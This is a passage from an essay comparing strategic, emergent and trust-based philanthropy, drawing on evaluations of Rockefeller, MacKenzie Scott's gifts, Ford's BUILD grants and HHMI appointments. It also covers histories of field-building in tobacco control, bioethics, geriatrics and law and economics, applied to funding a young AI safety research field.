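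The two accounts disagree about the turn to policy in 2010. Kania, Kramer and Russell treat it as a success of emergent strategy, since staff noticed an opening that nobody could have anticipated in 2008. Jackson and Harji list it among the things that did not work. Policy had been central to the growth of microfinance and community development finance, and they think the foundation could have learned from that history and started sooner. If they are right, ordinary research at the beginning would have worked better than adapting two years later.

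### Is emergent strategy a different doctrine?

Peter Frumkin of the University of Pennsylvania accused the 2014 article of attacking a straw man, a funder who follows a fixed plan whatever happens. Few people defend that approach. He argued that the harder problem is that funders can't control most of what determines the result. A foundation that improves teaching still can't control parents' working hours, local school budgets or bus schedules. To act at all, it has to choose part of the problem, and what it leaves out may matter more. Adapting doesn't remove this limit, and a strategy that tried to respond to everything would be very expensive. Rockefeller's experience supports the last point, at least where staff time is concerned. The evaluators found the team stretched, partly because it was making many small, short grants while also running a movement.

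In their reply to critics, Kania, Kramer and Russell agreed that changing plans in unexpected circumstances is common sense, but said that many foundations' procedures don't allow it. They also repeated a question from Zia Khan of the Rockefeller Foundation about how to tell whether a missed goal is a natural result of working in a complex system or the result of poor work. They called this a central challenge but did not resolve it.

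Brest accepted that some problems are too ill-defined to plan for in advance, but he thought a funder could approach them strategically while it was still defining them. It can test possible solutions on a small scale and watch for unintended effects, so that it might eventually understand the problem well enough to plan. His example was cybersecurity, where privacy, policing and business interests conflict and no ideal outcome is obvious. Hewlett decided to build a field of people able to develop solutions rather than promote particular ones.

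Advocacy needs a different adjustment. Brest drew on Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt, who compared the long campaign for US health care reform with the campaign for a cap on carbon emissions. Both campaigns had years of preparation, broad coalitions and a lot of money, but only the first produced a law. Because tactics that work once may not work again, Teles and Schmitt advised funders to judge the advocates, especially how well they react to surprises, more than any single plan. For basic research and the arts, Brest recommended supporting strong institutions and letting them use their local knowledge to divide the money, though he admitted that much of the work would lead nowhere.

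With so many adjustments, it becomes hard to say what strategic philanthropy rules out. Bruce Sievers, also a former foundation president, made this point in his response to Brest. He wrote that if being strategic means starting with some idea of what one wants and working toward it in steps, the word applies to almost every grantmaker. I think this is a fair criticism of the label. But the expected-return test still has some content, because under it a funder should accept likely failure when the possible benefit is large enough and stop paying for reports that nobody will use.

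### The objection from democracy and civil society

Some critics object to strategic philanthropy even where it works. William Schambra, then at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, argued against it in a 2013 speech to the Hewlett Foundation, *The Problem of Strategic Philanthropy (According to Bill Schambra)*. In the writings that Brest quotes, he argued that Americans learn to govern themselves by running local associations, even amateurish and redundant ones. He therefore wanted funders to find and support neighborhood leaders with concrete ideas, even if this meant treating symptoms instead of root causes, because symptoms are what the people involved consider important.

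Brest answered that elderly or homeless people are hardly better off with a bumbling charity than with a competent one. He added that most local groups rely on their members and get little help from foundations, and that a funder who wants a stronger civil society can pursue that goal strategically. These are good replies to the claim about services. They are weaker against Schambra's claim about citizenship, since a neighborhood learns less about governing itself from carrying out someone else's plan, however well, than from making its own.

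Sievers argued that an investor who buys a company may direct it, but a donor only supports the people doing the work. In his view, a donor who behaves like an owner replaces an equal relationship with control from the top. He thought grantees defer more to a funder that has spelled out exactly what it wants. Brest agreed that funders should involve their main grantees in planning. He also thought a funder whose goals are close to a grantee's should normally give unrestricted money. But funders who consult grantees still make the final decision. Brest referred readers to a debate published elsewhere on the broader complaint that wealthy donors answer to nobody.

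The objection applies unevenly to research. When a funder chooses the agenda of a small field, researchers lose some of their ability to settle by argument which questions matter. The people the research is meant to protect have little say whether the funder or the researchers choose.

### The 2024 dispute

In his 2015 response to Brest, Kramer replaced the flight plan with a hot-air balloon, whose pilot can rise or sink to catch different winds but can't steer directly. By 2024 he had given up on strategic philanthropy. In *Where Strategic Philanthropy Went Wrong*, Kramer and Steve Phillips, a political writer and major donor, wrote that it had been "astonishingly ineffective" against society's most urgent problems. They traced the failure to three assumptions: that people in need can't solve their own problems, that wealthy donors know how to solve them, and that nonprofits can do the work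 of government.

Their main evidence was that US giving rose from $55 billion in 1980 to $485 billion in 2022, about a 300 percent increase after inflation, while the poverty rate hardly changed. They also noted that even successful programs reach few people. Nurse Family Partnership, which sends nurses to low-income first-time mothers, has had decades of support and serves 55,000 mothers a year, but 1.5 million babies are born to low-income American families each year.

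They proposed "empowerment philanthropy", in which funders pay for unconditional cash transfers, mutual support among poor families and voter engagement, without deciding the outcomes in advance. It goes further than trust-based philanthropy, which lets nonprofits pursue their missions freely, by leaving the choices to the people nonprofits serve.

The national figures are not enough to support the conclusion. Kramer and Phillips concede that conditions might have been worse without philanthropy, and they argue that government policy largely determines poverty, which makes the poverty rate a poor measure of what foundations achieve. Kramer also wrote in 2015 that most charitable giving comes from loyalty to a community or a personal relationship and isn't meant to change the world, so the growth in total giving is weak evidence about strategic giving. The point about scale is stronger, but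 it is a better argument against expecting nonprofits to replace government than against planning.

Jodi Nelson and Fay Twersky of the Arthur M. Blank Family Foundation called the article a caricature. They knew of no foundation that thinks it replaces government, and they listed successes that foundations had helped bring about, including hospice care, 911 emergency services and the global immunization drive that sharply reduced polio. Strategic funders also played a part in the rise of cash transfers. GiveDirectly, the charity that helped popularize them, started with grants from Google and Good Ventures. A funder can evidently choose a method carefully and still let recipients decide how to spend the money.

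Ruth Levine, a longtime grantmaker, similarly argued in *Friday Notes, May 31, 2024* (Levine, 2024) that strategic philanthropy needs only a goal, a theory of how to reach it and a way to measure progress and adjust, and that empowerment philanthropy is therefore a strategy. Phil Buchanan, who heads the Center for Effective Philanthropy, observed in *Here We Go Again (and Again and Again)* (Buchanan, 2024) that Kramer had by then promoted four approaches that were often in tension with one another. Buchanan usually favors work that the affected communities have devised, but he made an exception where expertise is crucial, as in inventing a vaccine.

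The defenders' list of successes has its own weakness, because it leaves out the failures. Neither side has compared similar funders that use different methods. Brest admitted that such an experiment would be hard to design, and that the case for strategic philanthropy ultimately depends on the belief that deliberately pursuing an outcome makes it more likely.

### What each doctrine would do in a young research field

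Consider again a new field that studies why software fails. It needs a dataset of 50,000 failures, each labeled with its cause. This looks like a complicated problem, because if the first labels are poor, the team can find the errors, rewrite its instructions and do better with the next batch. A strategic funder would specify the dataset's size and acceptable error rate, estimate the cost, choose a team and pay in stages. It could find the team through a public call or recruit one directly, since either is compatible with strategic philanthropy.

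Kania, Kramer and Russell would do nearly the same, because they recommend ordinary planning for complicated problems. They would probably add that getting rival research groups to use the dataset is a complex problem, and would ask those groups what to record before anyone starts labeling. Rockefeller had this problem with its rating system for impact investing funds. The system was analytically sound, but it took so much time to use that its makers had to streamline it, and adoption was slower than expected.

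Suppose the field also doesn't know which of five research agendas will lead to reliable software. This problem looks complex because a result in one agenda can change the value of the others, researchers move toward whatever seems to be working, and the software keeps changing. But it isn't quite like a social problem, because researchers can repeat one another's experiments and a negative result may hold everywhere. As the field learns, parts of the search may become complicated rather than complex.

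Under Brest's approach, the funder would support several agendas, including long shots that could have a large benefit. It would choose researchers for their record and ability to respond to surprises, leave the methods to them, and test ideas cheaply before expanding them. Under emergent strategy, the funder would bring researchers together, including those it doesn't fund, to agree on broad questions. It would then watch which lines of work attract good people and produce results, move money toward them, and pay for tools and meetings that help everyone.

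Following attractors is risky in a field with one dominant funder. If the funder gives generously to one agenda, students will join it, conferences will feature it and other groups will adopt its vocabulary. The funder may then mistake this activity for independent evidence that the agenda is promising. Rockefeller could at least see whether banks and governments would put in their own money. In AI safety, where Coefficient Giving is the dominant funder, a result that an unfunded skeptic can reproduce is better evidence for an agenda than the number of people working on it.

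Measurable milestones suit the dataset, but on an open research question they reward work that is easy to count. A researcher who discovers in month four that the question was wrong may finish the promised experiments anyway. Under either doctrine, that researcher could change direction, though Brest would be more likely to ask what the funder had expected and whether the reasons for changing were good. Khan's question is easier to answer if the funder writes down at the start which findings would make it drop an agenda. When a program changes course, as ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme in Britain later did, outsiders can then check the change against what the funder wrote instead of relying on its later account.

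## Trust-based philanthropy and unrestricted multi-year grants

A funder that writes down which findings would make it drop a research agenda still makes that decision itself. It could instead leave the decision to the people it pays. Trust-based philanthropy is an approach in which funders give organizations money for several years, let them spend it as they judge best and ask for little paperwork in return. The usual definition is the list in the Trust-Based Philanthropy Project's *6 Practices of Trust-Based Grantmaking*, from an initiative that promotes the approach to donors:

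- Give multi-year, unrestricted funding.
- "Do the homework", which means that the funder finds out about possible grantees itself instead of making them prove themselves on forms.
- Simplify and streamline paperwork.
- Be transparent and responsive.
- Ask grantees for feedback and act on it.
- Offer support beyond the check, such as introductions to other donors.

These practices combine several things that a funder can offer separately. A multi-year grant lets a grantee hire people and plan ahead, even if all the money is for one project. An unrestricted grant lets the grantee move money between projects, even if the grant lasts only a year. Light paperwork saves staff time. A funder can also let grantees choose their goals and strategy as well as their spending. An unrestricted grant doesn't guarantee this, because a grantee that hopes for renewal may still defer to the program officer.

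### Choosing recipients actively, then leaving them free

The list doesn't specify how a funder should find the organizations it trusts. The Trust-Based Philanthropy Project (2022) noted in its guide for funders that there was no consensus on whether open applications or invitations work better. Doing the homework even encourages active searching, since the funder has to learn about organizations that may never have written to it. Trust-based philanthropy is therefore mainly about what happens after a funder selects its grantees.

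MacKenzie Scott, whose fortune comes from Amazon, has sought out recipients and let them decide how to use the money on a larger scale than any other donor. *Breaking the Mold* (Smith Arrillaga, Buteau and colleagues, 2025) reports that she gave more than $19 billion in unrestricted gifts to more than 2,000 organizations in five years. Her team found most of the recipients through private research, looking for stable finances, several years of results, evidence of outcomes and experienced leaders. Many recipients didn't know they were being considered. The gifts had no spending deadline and required little or no reporting.

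Scott was active in finding recipients, but she funded existing organizations and didn't tell them what to do next. In 2023 she also held an open call with a multistep application, which led to 361 of the 2,325 grants listed on her website.

### What Scott's recipients reported

For three years, the Center for Effective Philanthropy followed the organizations that Scott's team had found privately. In the first year, 277 of more than 700 nonprofits answered its survey, and nearly 90 percent of them had never received a larger unrestricted donation (Fortune, 2022). For the final year, Smith Arrillaga and colleagues invited about 1,900 organizations, and 813 (43 percent) responded. The median gift was $5 million, or 77 percent of the recipient's budget for the previous year. By comparison, the median grant from the larger foundations in the center's records was $123,000.

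Seventy percent of the leaders thought the gift had significantly strengthened their ability to achieve their mission, or would do so, and another 23 percent thought it had done so moderately. Only 2 percent had major difficulty receiving or using the money. The center itself had received $10 million from Scott, but it paid for the study with other donors' money.

Some of the answers are questionable. About half the leaders said the gift had let them take risks they wouldn't have considered before, usually by starting new programs. Yet among those who rated their new programs, fewer than 1 percent called them unsuccessful, while 56 percent called them very successful and 26 percent thought it was too early to tell. Real risks should produce more failures, so perhaps the risks were small, or leaders didn't want to report failures or hadn't recognized them yet. Nearly a third of the organizations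 were collecting no information about how the gift affected the people they serve. The others usually counted the people they served, and only 2 percent of all the organizations ran a randomized trial.

The final report added a comparison group, but only for finances. Smith Arrillaga and colleagues used US tax filings to match recipients with nonprofits of similar size, subject and mix of income that had received nothing from Scott. Two years after the gift, the median recipient's expenses had grown by nearly 50 percent, compared with about 25 percent in the comparison group. Recipients also had enough reserves to cover twice as many months of expenses.

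An organization that receives $5 million will almost always spend or save more, so these figures are evidence that recipients managed the money prudently, but not that they did more good with it. The matching also left out leadership and past results, two of the qualities Scott's team had looked for. An organization with excellent leaders might have grown faster than its match even without her gift.

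Other foundations worried most about a funding cliff, in which an organization expands after one large gift and can't cover its new costs when the money runs out. In a separate survey of foundation leaders, 62 percent named this as one of the greatest drawbacks of Scott's approach. Recipients were less worried, with 7 percent expecting a lot of difficulty covering continuing costs and 21 percent expecting some. Half had found fundraising easier since the gift, and only 7 percent had heard from a funder that it was stopping its support because of Scott's.

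But only 15 percent of recipients had spent all the money, and even those that received gifts in 2020 had typically spent about 60 percent by mid-2024. Most recipients had therefore not yet had to manage without it.

### Ford's five-year grants

The Ford Foundation used to make mostly project grants of one or two years, even to organizations it funded year after year. By Ford's own account in Devex's *Ford Foundation puts the grantee in the driver's seat*, the program officer often had a vision and looked for nonprofits to carry it out. In 2016 Ford began Building Institutions and Networks (BUILD), which gave some social justice organizations flexible five-year grants. The grants included support for strengthening the organization itself, and each grantee chose what to strengthen.

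Root (2025) reported in *The Ford Foundation’s BUILD initiative is over — but its influence isn't* that Ford's staff picked BUILD's recipients from the foundation's existing grantees, without applications. About 350 nonprofits shared $2 billion over a decade.

Ford commissioned two evaluations of BUILD from the consulting firm NIRAS. *BUILD Developmental Evaluation* (Bisiaux, Dwyer-Voss et al., 2022) surveyed all the grantees in 2021, and 124 (44 percent) responded. Seventy percent of the respondents thought that BUILD's support for their institutions had contributed to their impact to a large extent. *Longitudinal evaluation of BUILD* (Dwyer-Voss, Bisiaux et al., 2025) surveyed the 289 organizations that had received grants in the program's first four years. It received 110 usable responses (38 percent), and 83 percent of these respondents credited BUILD to a large extent.

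The evaluators took the increase as a sign that impact takes time to appear, but some of the increase may come from a change in who responded. Organizations in the Global South reported larger effects than American ones, and they made up 48 percent of the later respondents but 39 percent of the grantees.

The evaluators also interviewed grantees and their partners, and compared what they heard with financial records, news articles and government reports. But they relied heavily on grantees' accounts of themselves, and a grantee hoping for renewal has reason to praise the program. Organizations with a second BUILD grant gave the program more credit than those that had moved to other Ford funding or were still waiting to hear. Longer support, gratitude or Ford's choice of whom to renew may explain this.

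Dwyer-Voss and colleagues wrote that a control group was impossible, which seems too strong. Ford chose the organizations from among its own grantees, so the evaluators could have compared them with similar grantees that Ford did not choose. The comparison would have been imperfect, since Ford presumably had reasons for its choices, but it would have shown whether organizations on ordinary grants also thought their impact was growing.

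Bisiaux and colleagues found that uncertainty about what would follow the grant limited its benefits for a quarter of grantees. Some started cutting back in the third year, so they planned confidently for only part of the term. Others assumed that Ford would renew and budgeted accordingly. In November 2025 Ford announced that it was ending BUILD, though Root reported that it would still pay the remaining $130 million it had committed. Ford also said that more than 80 percent of its grants were now flexible and multi-year.

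### Howard Hughes investigators and NIH grantees

The closest test from research compares two ways of funding biomedical scientists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large private funder, appoints scientists for renewable terms, which lasted five years in the 1990s and now last seven. The scientists stay at their universities and can change direction whenever they like, and the institute is fairly tolerant of early failure. A standard grant from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US government funder of medical research, pays for a project described in advance, and the funding may not be renewed if the scientist has produced little by the end.

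HHMI picks scientists who are already doing unusually well, so a simple comparison with other NIH grantees would make its support look better than it is. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, tried to correct for this in three steps:

1. They took 73 scientists whom HHMI had appointed between 1993 and 1995. For comparison they took 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes from other private funders, which meant that expert judges had found them promising too.
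2. From each scientist's background and earlier work, they estimated the chance that HHMI would appoint someone like that. They then gave more weight to the prizewinners who most resembled the appointees. This is called propensity-score weighting.
3. They compared how much each group's output changed after the appointments, instead of comparing its level. This is called difference-in-differences. To use invented numbers, suppose HHMI scientists went from two highly cited papers a year to four, while similar prizewinners went from two to three. The method would credit the appointment with one extra paper.

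The HHMI appointment raised the number of papers scientists published by an estimated 39 percent, and the number in the most cited 1 percent by 96 percent. HHMI scientists also moved further from their earlier topics and produced 35 percent more flops, meaning papers that, after adjusting for age, had fewer citations than the scientist's least cited paper from before the appointment.

Azoulay and colleagues saw the flops as a sign that HHMI had changed how its scientists worked. If HHMI had merely picked scientists who were about to succeed, those scientists should have failed less often. The argument is reasonable, but the numbers support it only weakly. Flops rose by about as much as total output, so their share of the scientists' papers was roughly what it would have been without the appointment. The near doubling of top papers and the change of topics are better evidence that the scientists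 were exploring more.

Selection remains a concern because HHMI's judges read recommendations and considered research plans, so they may have noticed promise that didn't yet show in publications. Difference-in-differences removes a constant gap between two groups, but not one that was about to widen anyway. A stronger test would randomly assign equally promising scientists to one kind of support or the other. The HHMI name may also attract good students and more citations, and an appointment brings money as well as freedom, so freedom may not explain the whole effect.

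A way of funding that works for 73 outstanding scientists may work less well when an agency has to extend it to thousands of others. *NIH Peer Review*, a later paper by Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso on how NIH might change its methods, estimates that the agency spends about $30 billion a year on biomedical research.

Nor can any of these studies show which feature of free, long-term funding matters most, because each program combined several:

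| | Scott's gifts | BUILD | HHMI appointment | Standard NIH grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Term | No deadline for spending | Five years | Five years in the 1990s, renewable | Usually three to five years |
| Use of money | Anything | Anything, with support for strengthening the organization | Research of the scientist's choice | The approved project |
| Accountability | Few reports or none | Yearly reports | Scientific review before renewal | Progress reports and a new application |
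| Selection | Private research by the donor's team | Staff choose from existing grantees | Competition among outstanding scientists | Peer review of applications |

Bisiaux and colleagues concluded that the flexibility of a BUILD grant mattered more to grantees than its size, though this conclusion again depends largely on what the grantees told them.

### Free money in a young field

Suppose a new team has a three-year grant to label 50,000 software failures by cause. In the fifth month, it finds that companies' published failure reports leave out too much to show the cause. If the grant is restricted, the team has to explain the problem to the funder, propose another plan and wait for an answer. If it fears losing the money, it may keep labeling. With an unrestricted grant, it can start interviewing engineers the next week.

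The argument for unrestricted funding is that early plans in a young field are often wrong, and the people doing the work usually discover this before the funder does. Having to ask permission to change the plan then delays or discourages the change. The Trust-Based Philanthropy Project's *5 Myths of Conventional Philanthropy* (2024) similarly reverses the usual worry about risk, warning that restricted funding may keep grantees from doing the most important work.

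In a human rights example from BUILD, Fundar, a Mexican group that promotes democracy, used its grant to help the parents of 43 students who had disappeared after police abducted them in 2014. Fundar had never worked in that area, but its staff saw the need, studied the psychological and social effects on the families and continued the work. They told Dwyer-Voss and colleagues that groups without such support might not have been able to respond.

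The argument also depends on grantees using their freedom well. The Project answers that the vast majority of nonprofit leaders believe passionately in what they do. That passion offers some protection against waste but none against sincere mistakes, and it may make a failing idea harder for a researcher to give up. Some donors also fear that giving without direction is riskier or less strategic, or that it might overwhelm the recipient, according to *The Trust-Based Philanthropy Conundrum* by Bridgespan, a consultancy that advises nonprofits and donors. Scott's recipients don't seem to have been overwhelmed, but her team had chosen them partly for their stability.

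None of this evidence is about newly formed groups, which is a serious difficulty for a funder trying to start a field. Scott's typical recipient had a staff of 50 and a budget of $7 million, Ford chose organizations it already knew, and HHMI chose scientists with outstanding records.

A funder can partly solve the problem by trusting a person instead of an organization. A founder may have done ten years of good research before the new organization has done anything, and a funder can then allow the kind of freedom that the founder of the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities had. But good researchers aren't always good managers. A funder could also start with a small unrestricted grant and increase it as results come in, which puts less money at risk but gives the founder less security.

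Funders may also reduce a young group's freedom without meaning to. BUILD required most grantees to assess their own organization with a trained facilitator before deciding what to strengthen. Bisiaux and colleagues found that some newer groups thought the exercise suited large, established organizations, because it asked about matters such as planning cycles and traditional boards. One group with a flat structure disliked it so much that it wrote down its own working principles so that funders would understand them. The group became clearer about what it wanted, but mainly by resisting the funder's idea of a healthy organization.

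Even a funder that trusts the right people can't rely on them to fill a gap that nobody has noticed. Unrestricted grants do lead to new work, and 61 percent of Scott's recipients had spent some of the money on new programs or planned to, but the recipients had thought of these programs themselves. If no organization in a field believes that somebody should inspect software independently, doubling their budgets won't lead any of them to do it. NIH has a similar reason to issue calls on topics it chooses, although most of its grantees propose their own.

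A funder can respond by choosing the gap and the founder itself and then giving an unrestricted grant, but these choices may later conflict. Suppose the founder of the inspection organization concludes after a year that training companies' own testers would do more good. Insisting on inspections would make the grant restricted after all, but agreeing to the change would leave the gap unfilled again. By then the founder probably knows more than the funder about inspecting software, though the funder may know more about who else could do it. The funder should probably let the founder switch, ask why inspection turned out to be less useful, and look for another inspector only if the answer is unconvincing.

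## How foundations have built new fields

If a funder recruits a founder to start an organization that inspects software, the field gains one organization. For inspection to last, other people have to learn to do it, agree on what a good inspection is, publish what they find and keep attracting money after the first funder leaves. Foundations have tried to make this happen in subjects from tobacco control to molecular biology. The histories of those attempts are the best available evidence on whether a funder can design a field or only speed up one that others have started.

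### What a field is and how funders assess one

Bridgespan's *The Strong Field Framework* (2009) defines a field as a community of organizations and individuals who work together toward a common goal using common approaches. The James Irvine Foundation commissioned the framework and used it to plan its own youth program in California. In the framework, a strong field has five components. The last column of this table, which is not Bridgespan's, roughly illustrates how they apply to AI safety.

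| Component | What a strong field has | AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Shared identity | Members who see themselves as one field and agree on its purpose and core values | Wide agreement on preventing serious harm, much less on how |
| Standards of practice | Written methods, models to copy, respected training and credentials | Training programs such as MATS, but no common credential |
| Knowledge base | Credible evidence that the methods work, researchers who improve them, places to debate and publish | A lot of research, but no method that experts trust to make a far more capable system safe |
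| Leadership and grassroots support | Influential leaders, exemplary organizations, broad support from the main groups involved | Prominent researchers and organizations, few large membership groups |
| Funding and supporting policy | Organized money from public, charitable and corporate sources, and policy that encourages good practice | Fast-growing grants, most of them from one funder, and laws that are still new |

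To assess a field, a funder first defines it as narrowly as possible. "Foster care", for example, includes too many people with conflicting goals. The funder then interviews people from every part of the field, including its critics. Bridgespan suggests 10 to 15 interviews for a quick assessment. A thorough one takes 25 to 50, along with group interviews and a committee of the field's leaders. In a made-up example about early learning in Washington state, everyone wants children to arrive at school ready to learn, but people disagree about terminology and about how to achieve this.

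This framework resembles Karnofsky's method of comparing a new field with a list of the parts that established fields contain. Both have the same weakness, which is that a missing component is a gap only if the field needs it. For example, Bridgespan noted that conflict resolution, which the Hewlett Foundation supported for two decades, succeeded without a broad base of popular support. The framework also does not address whether a funder should fill a gap itself or invite proposals.

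Eleven years later, *Field Building for Population-Level Change* (Farnham, Nothmann and colleagues, 2020) revised the framework for Bridgespan, based on a study of more than 35 fields and interviews with over 30 leaders. Its five characteristics are a knowledge base, a varied set of actors, a shared agenda, resources, and infrastructure (the organizations and meetings that connect everyone else). It also describes three phases, starting with an emerging field, where results are scattered. In a forming field, results become more consistent as groups start to coordinate. A field in the last phase, "evolving and sustaining", can solve much of its problem and keep adapting as conditions change.

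Relatively few of the fields had reached that last phase, and several had been emerging for decades. Farnham and colleagues found that many efforts had gone wrong because a few funders and leaders kept control and left out the people closest to the problem. This is a warning to active funders, but it applies less directly to research, because the 2020 report covers only fields that aim at social change and excludes academic subjects. The report is therefore more relevant to AI safety work on laws and standards than to experimental work.

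### The campaign against smoking

*Field Building on Multiple Timescales* (Nothmann, Farnham and Slobig, 2026) uses the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's work on tobacco, one of Bridgespan's favorite examples, to show a funder working on several time horizons. In the near term, a funder keeps important groups operating and reacts quickly to threats and opportunities. Over three to seven years, it pays for research and infrastructure, attracts other donors and builds ties with government. Over the long term, it gives the field's members room to decide what they want to achieve together.

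The foundation began in the early 1990s by supporting policy analysis and coalitions in the states. Five years later teenage smoking had jumped, and its staff concluded that this work was useful but not enough. They brought in a much wider group of people, including grassroots advocates, White House advisers and tobacco farmers, and paid for efforts to change how the public thought about smoking. They also helped launch the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, which coordinated the field and pressed for state taxes and tighter federal rules.

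The foundation was clearly active, since it helped create an organization for a purpose it had identified, but it is harder to say how much difference this made. Farnham and colleagues report that youth smoking fell from 36 percent in 1997 to 8 percent in 2018, a drop of nearly four-fifths. Nothmann and colleagues say the Campaign contributed to a 94 percent fall since 1996, citing the Campaign's own website. Both figures show a large fall, but not how far youth smoking would have fallen without the foundation. The change of plan is better evidence of good judgment, because staff saw that smoking was rising and didn't keep funding the same work.

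### Muehlhauser's survey of young fields

*Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (Muehlhauser 2017) gives short histories of bioethics, cryonics, molecular nanotechnology, neoliberalism, the conservative legal movement, American geriatrics, environmentalism and animal advocacy. Muehlhauser listed possible cases from existing collections, colleagues' suggestions and his own knowledge. He then chose mostly by how much a case resembled research on AI risk as it looked in mid-2016 and whether good sources existed. This was a sensible way to find lessons, but cases chosen this way can't be used to calculate a success rate for field-building.

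He found that most of the obvious ways to build a field have been tried, and that they often work. For an academic field, they include workshops, conferences, fellowships, courses, professorships, research centers and requests for proposals. He also found that fields vary hugely in who paid for them, whether the funders were active or passive, and how much of the growth came from deliberate effort rather than outside events.

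In the early 1980s the John A. Hartford Foundation dropped its other interests to build up geriatrics, the medical care of old people. By 2012 it had made 560 grants worth $451 million for research centers, training and new courses. It also worked with grantees to get questions about geriatrics into medical licensing exams, which gave schools a reason to teach the subject. Some of this work was disappointing, but Muehlhauser has little doubt that American geriatrics would have grown much more slowly without Hartford. The foundation was enlarging an existing field, which already had journals, textbooks and professional societies.

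American environmentalism grew mostly through grassroots activity. Foundations gave early money to almost every environmental organization founded in the 1960s and early 1970s, but large donors seem to have supported only a negligible share of the 12,000 or so local events on the first Earth Day in 1970. One of the movement's greatest successes was largely an accident that no funder could have planned. A senator wrote the National Environmental Policy Act with hardly any involvement from environmental groups, and a vague passage about impact statements was nearly dropped from the bill. Environmentalists later noticed that the passage let them sue federal agencies, and the courts interpreted it broadly.

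#### Bioethics

Bioethics is the case Muehlhauser studied most thoroughly. American doctors had long been the accepted authorities on medical ethics. From the 1960s, new treatments such as heart transplants raised questions that most doctors didn't want to spend time on. So did scandals such as the Tuskegee experiment, in which researchers withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis. Theologians and philosophers began working on these questions full-time. When courts and government commissions wanted experts in the 1970s and 1980s, these scholars were ready to advise them.

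Philanthropists paid for much of the early work in bioethics. Willard Gaylin and Daniel Callahan founded the Hastings Center in 1969 with money from the Rockefeller Foundation, two individual donors and a federal agency, and the journal it published soon became the field's leading journal. In 1971 the Kennedy Foundation paid to set up the Kennedy Institute of Ethics, which had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students within three years. The institute's early staff wrote two of the field's most influential texts. In 1972 none of the 94 medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics, but 84 percent of schools required one by 1984.

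Muehlhauser estimates that funders spent $10 million to $20 million from the late 1960s through the 1970s. He thinks they probably played a major role in transforming medical ethics, though people still argue about whether the change was for the better. But he couldn't tell whether these funders were active or passive. Gaylin and Callahan may have brought a finished plan to their donors, or a donor may have suggested half of it. The case is good evidence that a modest amount of money can help build a field, but it doesn't show who should design the plan.

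The timing may have mattered as much as the money. The historian Robert Baker, whom Muehlhauser quotes, points out that Europe faced the same new technologies, but its medical societies had kept their authority over ethics and bioethicists there remained less important. The American Medical Association, by contrast, had left ethical questions to each doctor's judgment since 1903. If Baker is right, a foundation that built the same two centers in Britain might have accomplished much less.

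#### Cryonics and molecular nanotechnology

Two of the fields in the survey, cryonics and molecular nanotechnology, hardly grew. Cryonics preserves people at very low temperatures in the hope that future medicine can revive them. Molecular nanotechnology is a proposal to build objects atom by atom with tiny machines. Philanthropists did much to keep both fields going for decades, but most scientists stayed away.

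The simplest explanation is that perhaps neither idea works. Muehlhauser suggests, with a lot of uncertainty, that the advocates also hurt their own cause by seeking popular attention before they had done much technical work and by dismissing the cryobiologists and chemists who could have joined them. Those scientists responded by shutting the advocates out. According to one cryonicist, who may be biased, cryobiologists changed the bylaws of their professional societies to block cryonicists from joining and threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels. When the US government began a large nanotechnology program, it gave little role to Eric Drexler, who had created the field, and focused mostly on more feasible chemistry and materials science.

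These cases show the risk of trying to create a field by hiring a few enthusiasts. A funder can pay their salaries indefinitely, but it can't make scientists in neighboring fields take them seriously. Publicity before there are results may make those scientists even less likely to do so.

### The conservative legal movement

It is much clearer who did what in the conservative legal movement. Muehlhauser mostly follows Steven Teles's 2008 history, *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement*, which he thought might be the most impressive of the more than 50 books he read or skimmed. By the 1960s, liberal lawyers were well established in law schools, government agencies and advocacy groups, with help from large Ford Foundation grants. Conservatives tried to compete in both universities and the courts, and at first did much better in universities.

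#### Henry Manne and the Olin Foundation

Their early success was law and economics, which uses economic reasoning to study legal rules. A scholar might ask whether making factories pay for pollution prevents it more cheaply than a ban would. The subject leaned conservative, though many of its scholars were not conservatives. It began at the University of Chicago in the 1940s and 1950s. Aaron Director, one of its founders, came there with money that Hayek had arranged from the Volker Fund, a private foundation.

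Much of the early growth of law and economics came from one law professor, Henry Manne, who repeatedly came up with programs and raised the money for them. He ran seminars of several weeks that taught economics to law professors, then others for federal judges. By 1990, 40 percent of federal judges had attended one. He also founded the first law-school center for the field and a fellowship that helped economics students get law degrees. Sixteen of the 33 fellows went on to academic posts. Some of his other projects failed. Muehlhauser classes much of the money Manne raised as passive funding because the plans were Manne's.

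The John M. Olin Foundation learned about law and economics from Manne and from its staff's own reading. In the early 1980s it began to fund programs and centers at elite law schools. Once Chicago, Yale and Harvard had them, other schools felt they had to keep up, and eight more followed between 1986 and 1989. Olin and other conservative foundations gave the field at least $4.45 million from 1985 to 1989 (over $9 million in 2017 dollars). Olin was by far the largest funder for decades. It became very active and eventually coordinated its spending with other large donors.

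Olin designed the expansion of a field whose main parts someone else had already invented and tested. Manne's center in Miami was running before Olin paid for similar ones. Designing this kind of expansion is much safer than planning an organization that has never existed.

#### The law firms and the Horowitz report

Conservative donors spent millions of dollars on nonprofit law firms to counter the liberal ones. Organizing the firms by region worked badly because they came to specialize in a place instead of an issue, while the important decisions were moving from the states to Washington. The firms also relied on local businessmen, who tended to abandon free-market principles whenever government help was good for their own companies. The firms mostly resisted liberal causes and had few goals of their own.

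In 1980 Michael Horowitz wrote a report for the Scaife Foundation that criticized almost all of this work, and it circulated widely among conservative donors. He argued that:

- groups should specialize by issue and function, and most should be near Washington
- the movement should depend less on business, which weakened both its principles and its moral reputation
- it should compete for young lawyers and ideas in the universities
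- it should plan for the long term instead of doing work that was easy to count but had little effect, such as filing briefs in other people's cases

This report and some lesser-known ones persuaded many foundations to cut back on the work that Horowitz had criticized. By the 1990s, the foundations had moved their money to groups that fitted his advice. One was the Federalist Society, which conservative law students had started in the early 1980s because they felt out of place in liberal law schools. Others were new law firms such as the Center for Individual Rights (1989) and the Institute for Justice (1991), which took important cases to the Supreme Court and won some of them, a record that none of the earlier firms had come close to matching.

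| Step | Who began it | What funders did |
|---|---|---|
| Seminars and the first law-school center | Manne | Paid for his plans |
| Centers at elite law schools | Olin Foundation, following Manne's model | Chose the strategy and coordinated other donors |
| Regional law firms | Unclear | Spent millions with little result |
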